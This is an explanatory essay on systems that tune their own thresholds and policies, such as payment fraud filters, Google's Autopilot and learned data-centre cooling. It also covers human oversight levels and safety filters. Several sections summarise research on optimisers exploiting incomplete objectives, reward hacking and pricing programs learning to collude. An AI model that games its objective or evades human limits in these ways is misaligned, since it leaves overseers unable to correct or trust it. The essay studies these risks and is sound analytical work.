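# Systems That Tune Their Own Thresholds and Policies, and What Human Control Remains

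## How a system comes to set its own rules

A self-tuning decision system is an automated system that changes its own thresholds or operating rules based on data, without a person choosing the new values. Such systems block card payments, set prices, raise alerts about failing servers and calculate how much collateral a trader must post. In older versions, an analyst or risk manager chose each threshold, watched the results, and changed the threshold when it stopped working well. This person is the configurer, meaning whoever sets and revises the thresholds, limits or rules an automated system uses to make decisions. When software does the revising, the configurer's work shrinks or moves elsewhere, and people disagree about how much control over the system the configurer loses as a result.

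### One payment, one threshold

Stripe, which processes card payments for online merchants, runs a fraud filter called Radar. A machine-learning model gives each payment a score from 0 to 99. By default, a score of 65 or more means elevated risk and 75 or more means high risk, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*. A merchant who blocks every high-risk payment is using a threshold of 75. A threshold is the value of a score or measurement at which a system acts, in this case by refusing the payment. A threshold is one part of a policy, the full rule that maps each situation to an action. The merchant's policy may also allow every payment from the firm's call centre and send prepaid-card payments above $1,000 to a person for review, both examples from Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules*.

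A false positive is an honest payment that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a fraudulent one that it lets through. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but adds false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) concludes that the threshold should depend on how many cases investigators can handle and how much risk the institution will accept. Because fraud is rare, even small error rates matter. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. In a million payments, that comes to roughly 1,000 frauds and roughly 1,000 honest payments blocked.

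Setting the threshold by hand means picking a point on this trade-off. Worldline, another payment processor, gives merchants a table in which 90% of orders score below 5, 5% between 5 and 10, 3% between 10 and 30, and 2% at 30 or above, so a threshold of 10 would block about 5% of orders. Sift, which sells fraud scores, gives an example in which a threshold of 60 blocks 4.88% of transactions. It leaves the customer to judge whether that is too many, since the answer depends on how much a fraud costs the business compared with losing a good customer. Adyen's *How do I adjust my fraud risk blocking threshold?* describes a similar arrangement, in which the engine compares each payment's risk level with the threshold in the merchant's own risk profile.

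### From a fixed number to a learned policy

A threshold set by hand becomes outdated when fraud changes, and also when the model that produces the scores changes. Sift's *Models in Disguise* (2017) describes the second problem. A new model may be better at separating fraud from honest orders but distribute its scores differently, so the same threshold blocks a different share of orders. Sift sometimes knew little or nothing about the thresholds its customers used. It collected about 300,000 scores from each model and converted every new score into the old score with the same rank. Each customer's threshold then kept its effect, but only because Sift had adjusted the scores.

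A merchant can instead fix the share of traffic to block and let the score threshold move. If the rule is to block everything above the 95th percentile of recent scores, the system blocks about 5% of payments whatever those scores are. Sift offers percentiles over the last one, five, seven or ten days, but warns that the cut-off can rise during a fraud attack and fall in a calm period. If the 95th percentile starts at a score of 80 and climbs to 82 during an attack, a payment at 81 goes through, though a fixed threshold of 80 would have stopped it. If the cut-off falls to 78 in a calm period, the system starts refusing payments at 79. The block rate stays level, but the amount of fraud that gets through changes. In the 2017 post's example, a merchant blocks the top 1% of orders. If fraud rises from 0.95% of orders to 1.5%, the rule misses fraud amounting to at least 0.5% of all orders. Sift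 advises customers to keep a fixed raw score beneath the percentile as a safety net.

A percentile rule sets a threshold from scores alone, whereas re-estimation also uses outcomes, such as which payments turned out to be fraudulent. For example, *KG-Commit* (2026) describes a software engineering tool that flags code changes likely to contain defects. The tool uses a threshold of 0.5 for its first 300 cases. After every 150 further cases, it switches to the threshold that would have performed best on the outcomes known so far, using a measure that balances missed defects against false alarms. The scoring model does not change. Across ten projects, the final thresholds ranged from 0.251 to 0.748, so no single hand-set value could have matched them all. The procedure that picks the new value is called a tuner because it changes thresholds or policies from data without a person choosing the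 result. The measure it maximises is its objective, the quantity that a self-tuning system has to raise or lower, including the weights on that quantity's parts.

The tuner can also learn a whole policy. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns which action in each situation brings the most reward over time. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (Shen and Kurshan, 2020) applied this to fraud alerts on about 724,000 historical card transactions. Every hour, the program chose one of eleven thresholds based on the hour, the value of the fraud caught and missed, the current threshold, and how much of the day's capacity of 500 alerts it had used. Any alert beyond the 500 was lost. The reward was the value of fraud caught minus the value of fraud missed, multiplied by the hour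 of the day so that the program would not use all its alerts in the morning.

The program learned to keep thresholds high early in the day, lower them during business hours and raise them again in the evening, a pattern nobody had written down. In simulation over a three-month test period, it saved a net $334,158, about 5% more than the $317,247 saved by the best fixed threshold. Shen and Kurshan chose to leave false alarms out of the reward, so a needless alert to an honest customer carries no penalty beyond using some of the day's capacity.

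A system can adjust its own threshold without having learned how to do so. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, includes a policy that raises the alert threshold as the analysts' queue grows, up to a ceiling of 0.999. The threshold may change from hour to hour, but the designers fixed the rule for changing it before the test runs began.

Stripe is moving its merchants from setting a blocking threshold themselves to choosing a goal for a system that sets it. According to Stripe's *Radar risk settings*, new settings "permanently replace" the default blocking rule and manage the threshold automatically. The merchant picks one of three goals: maximise protection, balance risk and revenue, or maximise revenue. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* says that choosing a goal switches off the old score-based rule, and the merchant cannot switch it back on. Another control tightens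 blocking when Stripe detects an attack and relaxes it afterwards. Merchants can still write their own rules and, as an exception to automatic management, can enter a threshold for one of the controls after testing it on past payments. The account then appears in "Manual mode".

### When the system adapts

How often a tuner acts affects how much of its work a person can follow. *Dynamic AI-Enabled Computerized Systems for GMP Usage* (Müller, Keine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes static systems, where people verify each new model version before it goes into use, from dynamic ones, which update themselves. The paper covers good manufacturing practice, the quality rules for making medicines, but its four kinds of dynamic system apply just as well to payments.

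- Adaptation by schedule follows the clock. On a page from 2021 Stripe advertised the ability to retrain its fraud models every day.
- Adaptation by volume waits for a set amount of new data, such as the 150 cases in *KG-Commit*.
- A performance trigger starts an update when a monitored measure, for instance the error rate, crosses a limit. The trigger has a threshold of its own, which somebody has to choose.
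- Adaptation with every data point has no waiting period at all. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system in use at Amazon in which each order whose outcome becomes known shifts the weights on several fraud-scoring models, "without human intervention".

When a system updates daily or every 150 cases, people can compare its successive versions. Müller and colleagues recommend creating interim versions of systems that change with every order, since these have no natural stopping point. Draft European manufacturing rules go further and would exclude models that learn during use from critical applications.

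All four kinds can develop feedback loops, in which a system's outputs change the data it later learns from. Fraudsters probe a filter until they find what passes, and their orders then cluster just below the cut-off. Butler and colleagues respond by giving orders near the cut-off more weight in the next update, which moves the filter and gives fraudsters a new boundary to find. The system thus helps cause concept drift, a change over time in the relation between what a model observes and what it has to predict. Feedback also arises without an adversary. In the alert system that Shen and Kurshan studied, frauds among the dropped alerts were never labelled "fraud", so the choice of threshold partly determined what the data would contain.

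### Where a person can act

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a 1964 scheme from management theory that divides an organisation's work into three levels: strategic planning, management control and technical control. For a self-tuning system, it helps to distinguish five levels.

| Level | What a person does there | Example from card payments |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision | Approves, refuses or overrides one outcome | An analyst clears a payment in the review queue |
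| Threshold | Chooses the value at which the system acts | A merchant moves the block threshold from 75 to 80 |
| Tuner | Chooses the procedure that changes thresholds, its data and its timing | An engineer replaces monthly updates with hourly ones |
| Objective and constraint envelope | States what the tuner has to achieve and which limits it cannot touch | A merchant picks "Maximize revenue" and keeps a fixed score above which nothing passes |
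| Authority over the whole | Replaces, suspends or switches off the system | A bank goes back to its old rules after a bad update |

A constraint envelope is a set of hard limits on actions or settings. These limits operate outside the tuner, which cannot change them. Müller and colleagues describe a similar safeguard for drug manufacturing plants, in which a system that leaves a "controlled space" with numerical boundaries switches to a stable model that does not learn. Meta-level oversight is human control over the tuner, its objective, its limits and its change process, rather than over single settings.

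Different organisations may operate at different levels. A merchant using Stripe chooses among three goals, but Stripe built the tuner and decides what "balance risk and revenue" means in numbers. At Amazon, people supply the costs from which FraudFox derives its cut-off, and business limits such as how many investigations are feasible. They then choose from a set of solutions the software computes.

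The usual terms for human supervision refer to a loop. In the common usage set out in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a person in the loop takes an active part in the system's operation, a person on the loop supervises and steps in when necessary, and a system with humans out of the loop runs without direct human input. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines the on-the-loop case more exactly, as one in which the system produces a decision by default and a person has a separate way to prevent, modify or override that decision or the process itself.

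In everyday use, these terms mostly describe individual decisions. Radar decides in under 100 milliseconds, so nobody is in the loop for an ordinary payment, though an analyst is in the loop for payments that go to review. Neither arrangement determines who controls the threshold or the objective. Chiodo and colleagues record another term for those levels, human-in-command, which describes people who determine what the system does at a high level. The loop terms can also apply to setting the threshold, because a new threshold is itself a decision. A person who must approve it before it takes effect is in the loop for the tuner, even if they are out of the loop for every payment.

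*Humanwashing* (2026) objects to the metaphor of a human "in" or "on" a loop because it explains little about what that human can control, and adds that automated monitoring supplies only information. The objection has force, since Chiodo and colleagues describe an arrangement they call "trivial monitoring," in which the person can stop the system but cannot otherwise influence its result. A stop button alone falls well short of the conditions for being in control given in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*: the ability to set and re-set goals, a working control loop, a range of responses wide enough for the situations that arise, and subsystems whose goals agree with the overall one.

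Data protection authorities apply a similar test to single decisions. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator AEPD, counts human involvement as real only if the person has the authority and competence to change the outcome. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2026), wants oversight to be clearly defined, documented and proportionate to the risk. As the law firm DLA Piper reads it, the EDPS checklist covers whether operators have authority to suspend the system's outputs as well as override them.

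### What the configurer supplied besides a number

People who typed "75" into a settings page often used local knowledge to choose that number. Somebody has to know that a call centre exists to write the rule that lets its payments through. A merchant about to launch a product that thieves can easily resell knows this before it shows up in any payment data. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) lists harvests, remittance seasons and public holidays among the things that change how people move money, and a local analyst knows when all of these occur.

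A person who set a threshold also had a reason for the value. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) gives a synthetic example of an alarm for drift in a fraud model, where a lower setting makes the alarm more sensitive. The paper chooses 3, where it had used 4 for a trading model, because this kind of drift can expose a lender to liability for discrimination, which justifies a few more false alarms. Moving from 3 to 4 would roughly double the average time to detection, from 18 batches of data to 35. An auditor can dispute that reasoning. A learned threshold of 0.748 is chosen because it scored best on the available outcomes, so an auditor has little to dispute except the objective and the data.

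Finally, the person who configured the system was responsible for the setting. A customer whose payment failed, or a regulator who wanted to know why, could in principle reach whoever had chosen the threshold and could defend or change it. But many hand-set thresholds were not based on recent knowledge, and nobody remembered the reasons for them. Shen and Kurshan report that banks typically revisit fixed thresholds only when they retrain their models, every few years, and that in busy periods the alerts they drop can exceed 30% of capacity.

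Views differ on what control people keep over a system that sets its own thresholds and policies. Some hold that control passes to whoever sets the objective, since the tuner's choices follow from it. Others place control in the constraint envelope, the hard limits that the tuner cannot cross, and argue that people need not choose the values inside them. A third view, closer to auditing and software engineering, places control in the change gate, a test or approval that each new setting or model must pass before it takes effect. Sceptics answer that people keep only nominal control, which is formal authority over a system without the knowledge, time or means to use it effectively.

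## The view that control passes to whoever sets the objective

On this view, a person who states how bad each kind of mistake is has already decided where the threshold lies. Calculating it is clerical work, so a merchant who leaves that to software has still made the judgement.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a model estimates that a payment has probability p of being fraudulent. Let C be the cost of a false alert, such as an investigator's time and an annoyed customer, and let L be the loss from a missed fraud. Flagging the payment has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, since the alert is a mistake only if the payment is honest. Letting it through has an expected cost of pL. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

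(1 − p)C < pL, or p > C / (C + L).

With C = 5 and L = 95, the threshold is 0.05. The system flags a payment with a 6% chance of fraud, even though it is probably legitimate, because a missed fraud costs 19 times as much as a false alert. If C rises to 20, the threshold rises to about 0.17. Doubling both costs does not change the threshold, since only their ratio matters. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves this for any sensible two-by-two table of costs.

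The costs can also depend on the payment amount. In Elkan's credit-card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. So the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. Nobody could set a separate threshold by hand for every amount, but the four entries in the table determine the threshold for each one.

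The strongest argument for this view is the case where fraud becomes more common. Elkan derives how a probability estimate should change when the overall share of fraud changes, assuming that fraudulent and honest payments each look the same as before. If fraud doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% of payments, a payment that the old model put at 3% now has about a 5.8% chance of being fraudulent. With C = 5 and L = 95, the system should now flag it. On the old model's scale, the right threshold has fallen from 5% to about 2.6%, although the merchant's view of the costs has not changed. A merchant who kept the old model and its 5% threshold would accept more missed fraud per false alert than those costs justify. Letting software move the threshold here preserves the merchant's judgement about costs better than leaving it fixed.

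This method is in everyday use. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, starts from the default threshold of 0.5 and uses loan data and a table of costs to show why a different threshold may be better. Engineers who derive server alerts from a reliability target reason in much the same way.

### Administrators with goals and central banks with mandates

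In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), Kephart and Chess of IBM proposed this division of labour for whole computer systems. IBM had warned in 2001 that software was becoming too complex for people to manage. A database could have hundreds of adjustable parameters that few people knew how to set. Autonomic computing meant systems that "manage themselves given high-level objectives from administrators". An administrator would specify the business's goals, and software attached to each server or database would monitor it, analyse its behaviour, plan changes and carry them out.

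Kephart and Chess expected software to take over decisions gradually. It would first collect information for administrators, then suggest actions, and later make lower-level decisions itself. People would make fewer decisions, mostly at a higher level. Kephart and Chess saw this as a gain for administrators, who would no longer have to care about details such as where data was stored.

Economists make a similar distinction for central banks. Debelle and Fischer (1994), in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, separate goal independence from instrument independence. A central bank has goal independence if it can set the final aims of monetary policy, for example by deciding that stable output matters more than stable prices. It has instrument independence if it can choose how to pursue its aims. When they wrote, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because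 its contract with the government specified the goal. A bank told to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither kind.

Debelle and Fischer favour instrument independence without goal independence. Bringing inflation down quickly can reduce output and employment, and they argue that a bank isolated from political pressure should not decide how to make that trade-off. In a comment printed with the paper, the economist Robert Hall described one version of this arrangement, in which central bankers are "technicians, charged with maximizing the objective function we assign them". The evidence that this arrangement works better is thin. Across 17 industrialised countries, inflation was lower where the bank had a mandate for monetary stability and control of its instruments. But when Debelle and Fischer estimated both effects together, the estimated effect of the mandate was only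 about 1.4 times its standard error.

Their comparison also shows that an objective can be too vague to control anything. They judged that the US Federal Reserve had considerable goal independence because its mandate was so loose. Similarly, a Stripe merchant who chooses to "balance risk and revenue" names an aim without stating C or L.

### Google's Autopilot

The best-documented case for delegation comes from Google's internal computing clusters. Engineers there used to set processor and memory limits for each of their jobs. The scheduler could slow a task that exceeded its processor limit and kill one that exceeded its memory limit, so engineers set the limits higher than they needed. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that replaced these hand-set limits with learned ones. By 2020, the system managed jobs that accounted for over 48% of Google's resource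 use.

Autopilot sets limits in two ways. The simpler method takes a statistic from recent usage, such as the peak or the 98th percentile for memory, and adds a safety margin of 10–15%. It gives older data less weight, with a half-life of 48 hours for memory. The second method uses machine learning and starts from a cost function. For every possible limit, a model calculates

w₁ × (usage samples above the limit) + w₂ × (usage samples below it) + w₃ × (1 if the limit changes, otherwise 0).

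Autopilot runs many models, each of which picks the limit with the lowest total penalty and adds a margin. The models differ in their margins and in how quickly they discount old data. For each job, Autopilot uses the model that would have had the lowest penalty on past data, including an extra penalty for switching models.

The weights play the same role that C and L do. Rzadca and colleagues say the weights roughly correspond to the dollar value of lost opportunities and of infrastructure. The engineers choose them by simulating many combinations on saved usage records. They then inspect jobs with unusually bad results by hand and, if they find a result unacceptable, count those jobs more heavily in the next round. The engineers still make judgements, but about a handful of weights that apply to thousands of jobs.

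Rzadca and colleagues compared four groups of 5,000 jobs each. Under a hard limit, the scheduler kills a task as soon as it exceeds its memory limit. Under a soft limit, it kills the task only if the machine is also running short of memory. A job-day is one job running for one day. The last column counts the job-days on which at least five tasks, or a seventh of the job's tasks if that was more, ran out of memory.

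| Source of the memory limit | Average slack | Out-of-memory failures per task per day | Seriously affected job-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, hard limit | 60% | 0.069 | 807 |
| Engineers, soft limit | 46% | 0.019 | 994 |
| Autopilot, recent usage | 31% | 0.002 | 131 |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | 0.013 | 98 |

Autopilot wasted less memory and also had fewer failures, so it did not save memory at the expense of reliability. But the comparison is observational, because Google could not randomly assign large production jobs to Autopilot without their owners' consent. A second sample consisted of 500 jobs that moved to Autopilot in the same month. Their average slack fell from 75% to 20%, and job-days with at least one memory failure fell from 348 to 48. Nearly all of these jobs also moved from hard to soft limits, which could explain some of the drop in failures.

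The difference between the two Autopilot methods reflects a value judgement. The machine learning method saved more memory than the simpler one and caused more individual failures, though fewer serious ones. Rzadca and colleagues regard this as intended, because most Google jobs can lose an occasional task without harm. An owner whose job cannot tolerate such losses can say so, set upper and lower bounds, or supply a custom method for calculating the limits. Within three months of becoming available, custom methods managed 13% of the fleet's resources. Some owners knew things that past usage did not show, such as that a file server's load depends on the total size of its files.

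### What the argument needs

The case for delegation depends on four conditions. The objective must include everything the person cares about. The system must be able to measure each part of it. The person must know how much weight each part deserves, and must have foreseen every way the optimiser could score well.

Autopilot comes close to meeting all four conditions. It measures memory use continuously, its weights have a rough meaning in dollars, and it can do little except raise or lower a limit. Once it knows how much memory a job used, it can calculate what almost any other limit would have cost. A fraud filter cannot do this, because a bank usually never finds out whether a payment it refused was legitimate.

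A complete objective matters even in this simple setting. Rzadca and colleagues point out that a program told only to reduce slack could set every limit to zero, which would waste no memory but kill tasks constantly. The reward for Shen and Kurshan's fraud program had a less obvious gap, since it left out false alarms.

Small errors in the weights can also have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can reach a goal by way of a useful intermediate state. Reaching the goal brings a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. If the designer also gives a small reward for the intermediate state, the agent can earn M/20 on average by staying there, which is more than it would get by going for the goal. The agent then never moves on, even though the designer valued the intermediate state only as a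 means to the goal. A bank could make the same mistake by adding a small bonus for every alert its investigators close, since a system could then earn more from easy, worthless alerts than from finding fraud.

### Goodhart's law and incomplete objectives

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide to what people want once a person or program starts optimising it. It is the main objection to the idea that setting the objective is enough. Debelle and Fischer describe a version of it in a proposal to pay central bankers more when inflation is lower. If the government does not know the banker's preferences, the contract may encourage the banker to push inflation below the level best for society.

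Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the objection a mathematical form. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. They prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. This happens because the machine can improve its score by moving any resources that still go to an omitted attribute to an included one.

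Their example is a content-recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a true value of 16. As the system moves resources towards revenue and engagement, the true value rises to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each 7.07 and the other two are zero. The measured score rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1. Someone watching only the score would see steady improvement and not notice when further optimisation began to do harm.

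Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the true value can fall without limit. One is that an attribute left out of the objective can fall far enough. Many threshold systems do not meet this condition. For example, a payment filter can do no worse to honest customers than refuse all of them.

The harm an incomplete objective does also depends on how capable the optimiser is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its objective, have been harmless. They prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed objective based only on outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is sufficiently capable, while simple or random behaviour stays safe. The proof concerns agents that know their environment well and can choose among a vast range of strategies.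 A program that can only move a fraud threshold can do little that is unexpected, but the risk grows with the range of actions. Pricing programs designed only to raise profit, for example, may learn to collude.

Kephart and Chess anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that self-managing systems would reduce human error overall but "greatly magnify the consequences of any error humans do make in specifying goals". An attacker who altered a high-level policy would also gain more power. They wanted systems to check goals before acting on them and to reject any that were inconsistent, dangerous or impossible to meet.

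### Revising the objective

Defenders of the view reply that the objective doesn't have to be right the first time, because people can look at the results and change it. Marklund and colleagues agree that this usually fixes reward hacking, and their result about catastrophe applies to an objective that stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who updates the objective at regular intervals can, in theory, benefit from a machine that would otherwise do harm. Google's engineers do this when they examine the jobs with the worst results and adjust how much those jobs count.

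This reply assumes that people can see what the objective leaves out. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive version, the person chooses each new objective after seeing how resources are currently divided, so they must know about the omitted attributes as well as the included ones. A manager reviewing Shen and Kurshan's program would see the net savings, but would need complaints or another separate source of information to notice the honest customers it troubled.

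People must also be able to trace a bad result back to the objective. Kephart and Chess expected this to be very difficult, because a policy affects a system's behaviour only indirectly. One group at Google mistakenly blamed Autopilot for a job's memory failures and took a few weeks to discover that the cause was a rare bug in its own program. *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems*, which draws on field studies of system administrators, warns that replacing individual settings with high-level policies could make systems harder to manage. The administrators relied on rehearsing changes and knowing their systems' state. An administrator who no longer works with individual settings may know less about that state when the objective needs revising.

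## The view that hard limits around the tuner are enough

Defenders of hard limits concede that an objective may leave things out and that people may be unable to follow what a tuner has learned. They argue that neither problem matters much if the system cannot leave a region that people have defined. An operator who does not know why a learned controller runs a pump at 60% can still know that it will never run the pump above 80%. Limits are also easier to define than an objective, since people only have to identify the outcomes they refuse to accept.

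### Keeping a room below 27°C

Suppose the servers in a room warm it by 1.5°C every five minutes, and cooling at full power lowers its temperature by 3°C in the same time. If u is the share of full cooling in use, a room at temperature T will be at T + 1.5 − 3u five minutes later. The room must stay below 27°C. A learned controller chooses u to save energy, and a filter between the controller and the equipment can change that choice.

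Clipping is the simplest filter. It replaces any value outside a permitted range with the nearest permitted one, so if the operator allows no less than 30% cooling, a request for 10% becomes 30%. But this doesn't limit the temperature, which is what the operator cares about. At 30% cooling the room still warms by 0.6°C every five minutes, so it goes from 25°C to 27.4°C in twenty minutes without the controller using a forbidden setting.

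A rate limit restricts how far a setting can move at once. This gives people time to notice a bad trend, but it can also prevent a large correction when one is needed. If the room is at 26.8°C with cooling at 30%, and the setting can change by only 5 percentage points every five minutes, the next setting can be at most 35%, and the room reaches 27.25°C.

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, pairs a complex, unverified controller with a simple, verified one. The complex controller runs the system until a monitor switches to the simple one. In this room, the simple controller could apply full cooling. The learned controller can do anything below 25.5°C, because even five minutes without cooling would leave the room under 27°C. At 25.5°C or above, the monitor switches to full cooling. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller.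 But the monitor must switch early enough to prevent unsafe states. *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) describes versions that switch only after the system has entered at least one unsafe state.

Shielding, a method that Alshiekh and colleagues published in 2018, checks individual actions. Engineers specify the forbidden states and supply a model of how actions change the state. Software then works out which actions could make a forbidden state unavoidable, and the shield blocks those. With the room at 26°C, the shield would allow any cooling above about 17%, because the room would still be under 27°C five minutes later and full cooling could then lower the temperature.

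Control barrier functions, which Ames and colleagues brought into wide use in robotics, start to intervene before the last moment. The function measures the distance to the limit, here 27 − T. The filter lets each five-minute period use up only a fixed share of that distance, for example half:

27 − (next temperature) ≥ ½ × (27 − T).

Putting the room's equation into this rule gives the least cooling the filter will accept:

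u ≥ (1.5 − ½ × (27 − T)) / 3.

At 24°C or below, the minimum is zero and the filter never interferes. At 26°C it is 33%. If the controller always uses as little cooling as it can, the room warms from 26°C to 26.5°C, 26.75°C and 26.875°C, approaching 27°C without reaching it. Meanwhile, the minimum rises towards 50%, the setting that exactly offsets the servers' heat.

The table shows what each filter does when the room is at 26°C, cooling was last at 40%, and the learned controller proposes 20%.

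| Filter | Cooling applied | Temperature five minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 26.9°C |
| Clipping to at least 30% | 30% | 26.6°C |
| Rate limit of 5 percentage points | 35% | 26.45°C |
| Simplex, switching at 25.5°C | 100% | 24.5°C |
| Shield | 20% | 26.9°C |
| Control barrier function | 33% | 26.5°C |

Wang and colleagues' filter changes a proposed action only as much as needed to keep the predicted temperature safe. They contrast it with the common practice in learned cooling of subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a room gets too hot. A penalty discourages overheating without preventing it, and the program has to overheat the room repeatedly before it learns not to. In simulated data centres, the filter produced 94.5% to 99% fewer safety violations than penalties did. It also used 18% to 26.6% less total power than conventional control.

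### From advice to direct control

The best-known test of this approach took place in Google's data centres. In 2016, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that a system of neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling at a live site by up to 40% during tests. One set of networks predicted the site's energy efficiency, and another predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that each recommendation would stay within operating limits. Staff decided whether to carry out each recommendation.

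The operators found this too much work and asked for the savings without the manual steps. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the result. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and chose the actions it predicted would use the least energy within its safety constraints. It discarded actions whose effects it could not predict with confidence. It then checked the chosen actions against limits the operators had defined, and the data centre's control system checked them again against its own. If the learned system broke a constraint, control passed automatically to a neutral state, and operators could return to the old rules at any time.

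Over nine months, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% to about 30%. The earlier 40% saving from advice came from tests at one site and measured total cooling energy, while the 30% compared several sites with their own past efficiency. The two figures therefore don't show that direct control saved less than advice. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) records criticism that the 40% claim lacked peer review and that others could not reproduce it.

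*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a better-documented trial at two commercial sites, one a university and the other a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The trial alternated daily between a learned controller and rules that Trane, an equipment maker, had written and tuned for each site. Over three months at each site, the learned controller used about 9% less energy than the rules at one site and about 13% less at the other, after adjustment for weather and cooling demand.

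Its envelope had 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements such as temperatures and flow rates. Every five minutes the software generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed all the action limits. It then predicted the effect of each one and threw out those likely to break a measurement limit. To be cautious, it trained several networks on the same data and added a margin that grew with their disagreement:

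(average prediction) + α × (spread of the predictions) ≤ limit,

where α sets the degree of caution. The action limits were certain to hold, since the software never considered a setting outside them. The measurement limits depended on the predictions. The learned controller met them most of the time, about as often as Trane's rules did.

Meta was more cautious and trained its controller in a physics-based simulator, where mistakes could not overheat real servers. The controller set the airflow into a data centre, while the permitted ranges for temperature (18°C to 30°C) and humidity stayed fixed. In 2024, after a pilot of about three years in one region, Meta reported 20% less energy use by the supply fans and 4% less water use, and said it was extending the system to its other data centres.

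### Where learned cooling stands in 2026

Cooling has changed since those trials. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that most of the company's newest AI data centres pump liquid through the servers, because air can no longer remove the heat efficiently. Heat in such sites can rise within seconds when thousands of chips start a job together. In March 2026, Phaidra (2026) announced a learned controller that reads the servers' power use and adjusts the coolant before its temperature changes. Phaidra, which sells the controller, claims that it cut temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned conventional control in tests on working AI clusters. The cloud provider CoreWeave is installing it across its liquid-cooled sites. For an ordinary production data centre, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14% to 21% from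 a 2025 trial.

Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026) found that 37% of data-centre suppliers now offer AI features, with cooling among the leading uses. Operators are warier. In the institute's 2025 survey of more than 600 operators, reported by IEEE Spectrum, one in three would trust AI to control equipment and 14% would trust it to change equipment configurations. Dubie, in Network World, reports similar figures for 2026, when 31% trusted AI with equipment settings and 16% were comfortable with automated configuration changes. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) describes Google's 2016 result as still the industry's benchmark, but warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could achieve.

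### When the model behind the limit is wrong

Software can enforce a limit on a setting without a model, by reading the setting and blocking any value outside the limit, but enforcing a limit on temperature requires predicting what each setting will do. Suppose new servers heat the room by 2°C every five minutes, but the barrier filter still assumes 1.5°C. At 26°C it accepts 33% cooling and predicts 26.5°C, but the room reaches 27°C. If the learned controller keeps using the least cooling that the filter accepts, the temperature climbs and levels off near 28°C, even though the filter's predictions still satisfy the rule.

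Engineers can build in a margin for such errors in the model, though this reduces the energy savings. If they assume 2°C of heating and the true figure is still 1.5°C, the filter holds the room at 26°C, one degree colder than necessary.

Real models make subtler mistakes. Luo and colleagues found that their early networks' predictions of energy use and temperatures often did not depend on the controller's actions. Trane's rules had kept many settings constant, so the historical data showed little about the effects of changing them. The networks still predicted those data well, so a routine accuracy check would not have exposed the problem. The researchers found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing each prediction with what cooling engineers expected. Sensors also drifted during the trial and could jump when recalibrated, so a controller could keep the reported water temperature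 within a limit while the actual temperature was outside it.

Engineers working on adaptive control, the study of controllers that adjust themselves, met this problem decades earlier. In 1973 Åström and Wittenmark analysed the self-tuning regulator, which repeatedly estimates how a process responds and recalculates its own settings from the estimate. Such controllers worked well when the process matched the assumed type of model. In 1985 Rohrs and colleagues showed that adaptive controllers correctly proved stable for a simplified model of a process could become unstable if the real process had small, fast effects that the model left out.

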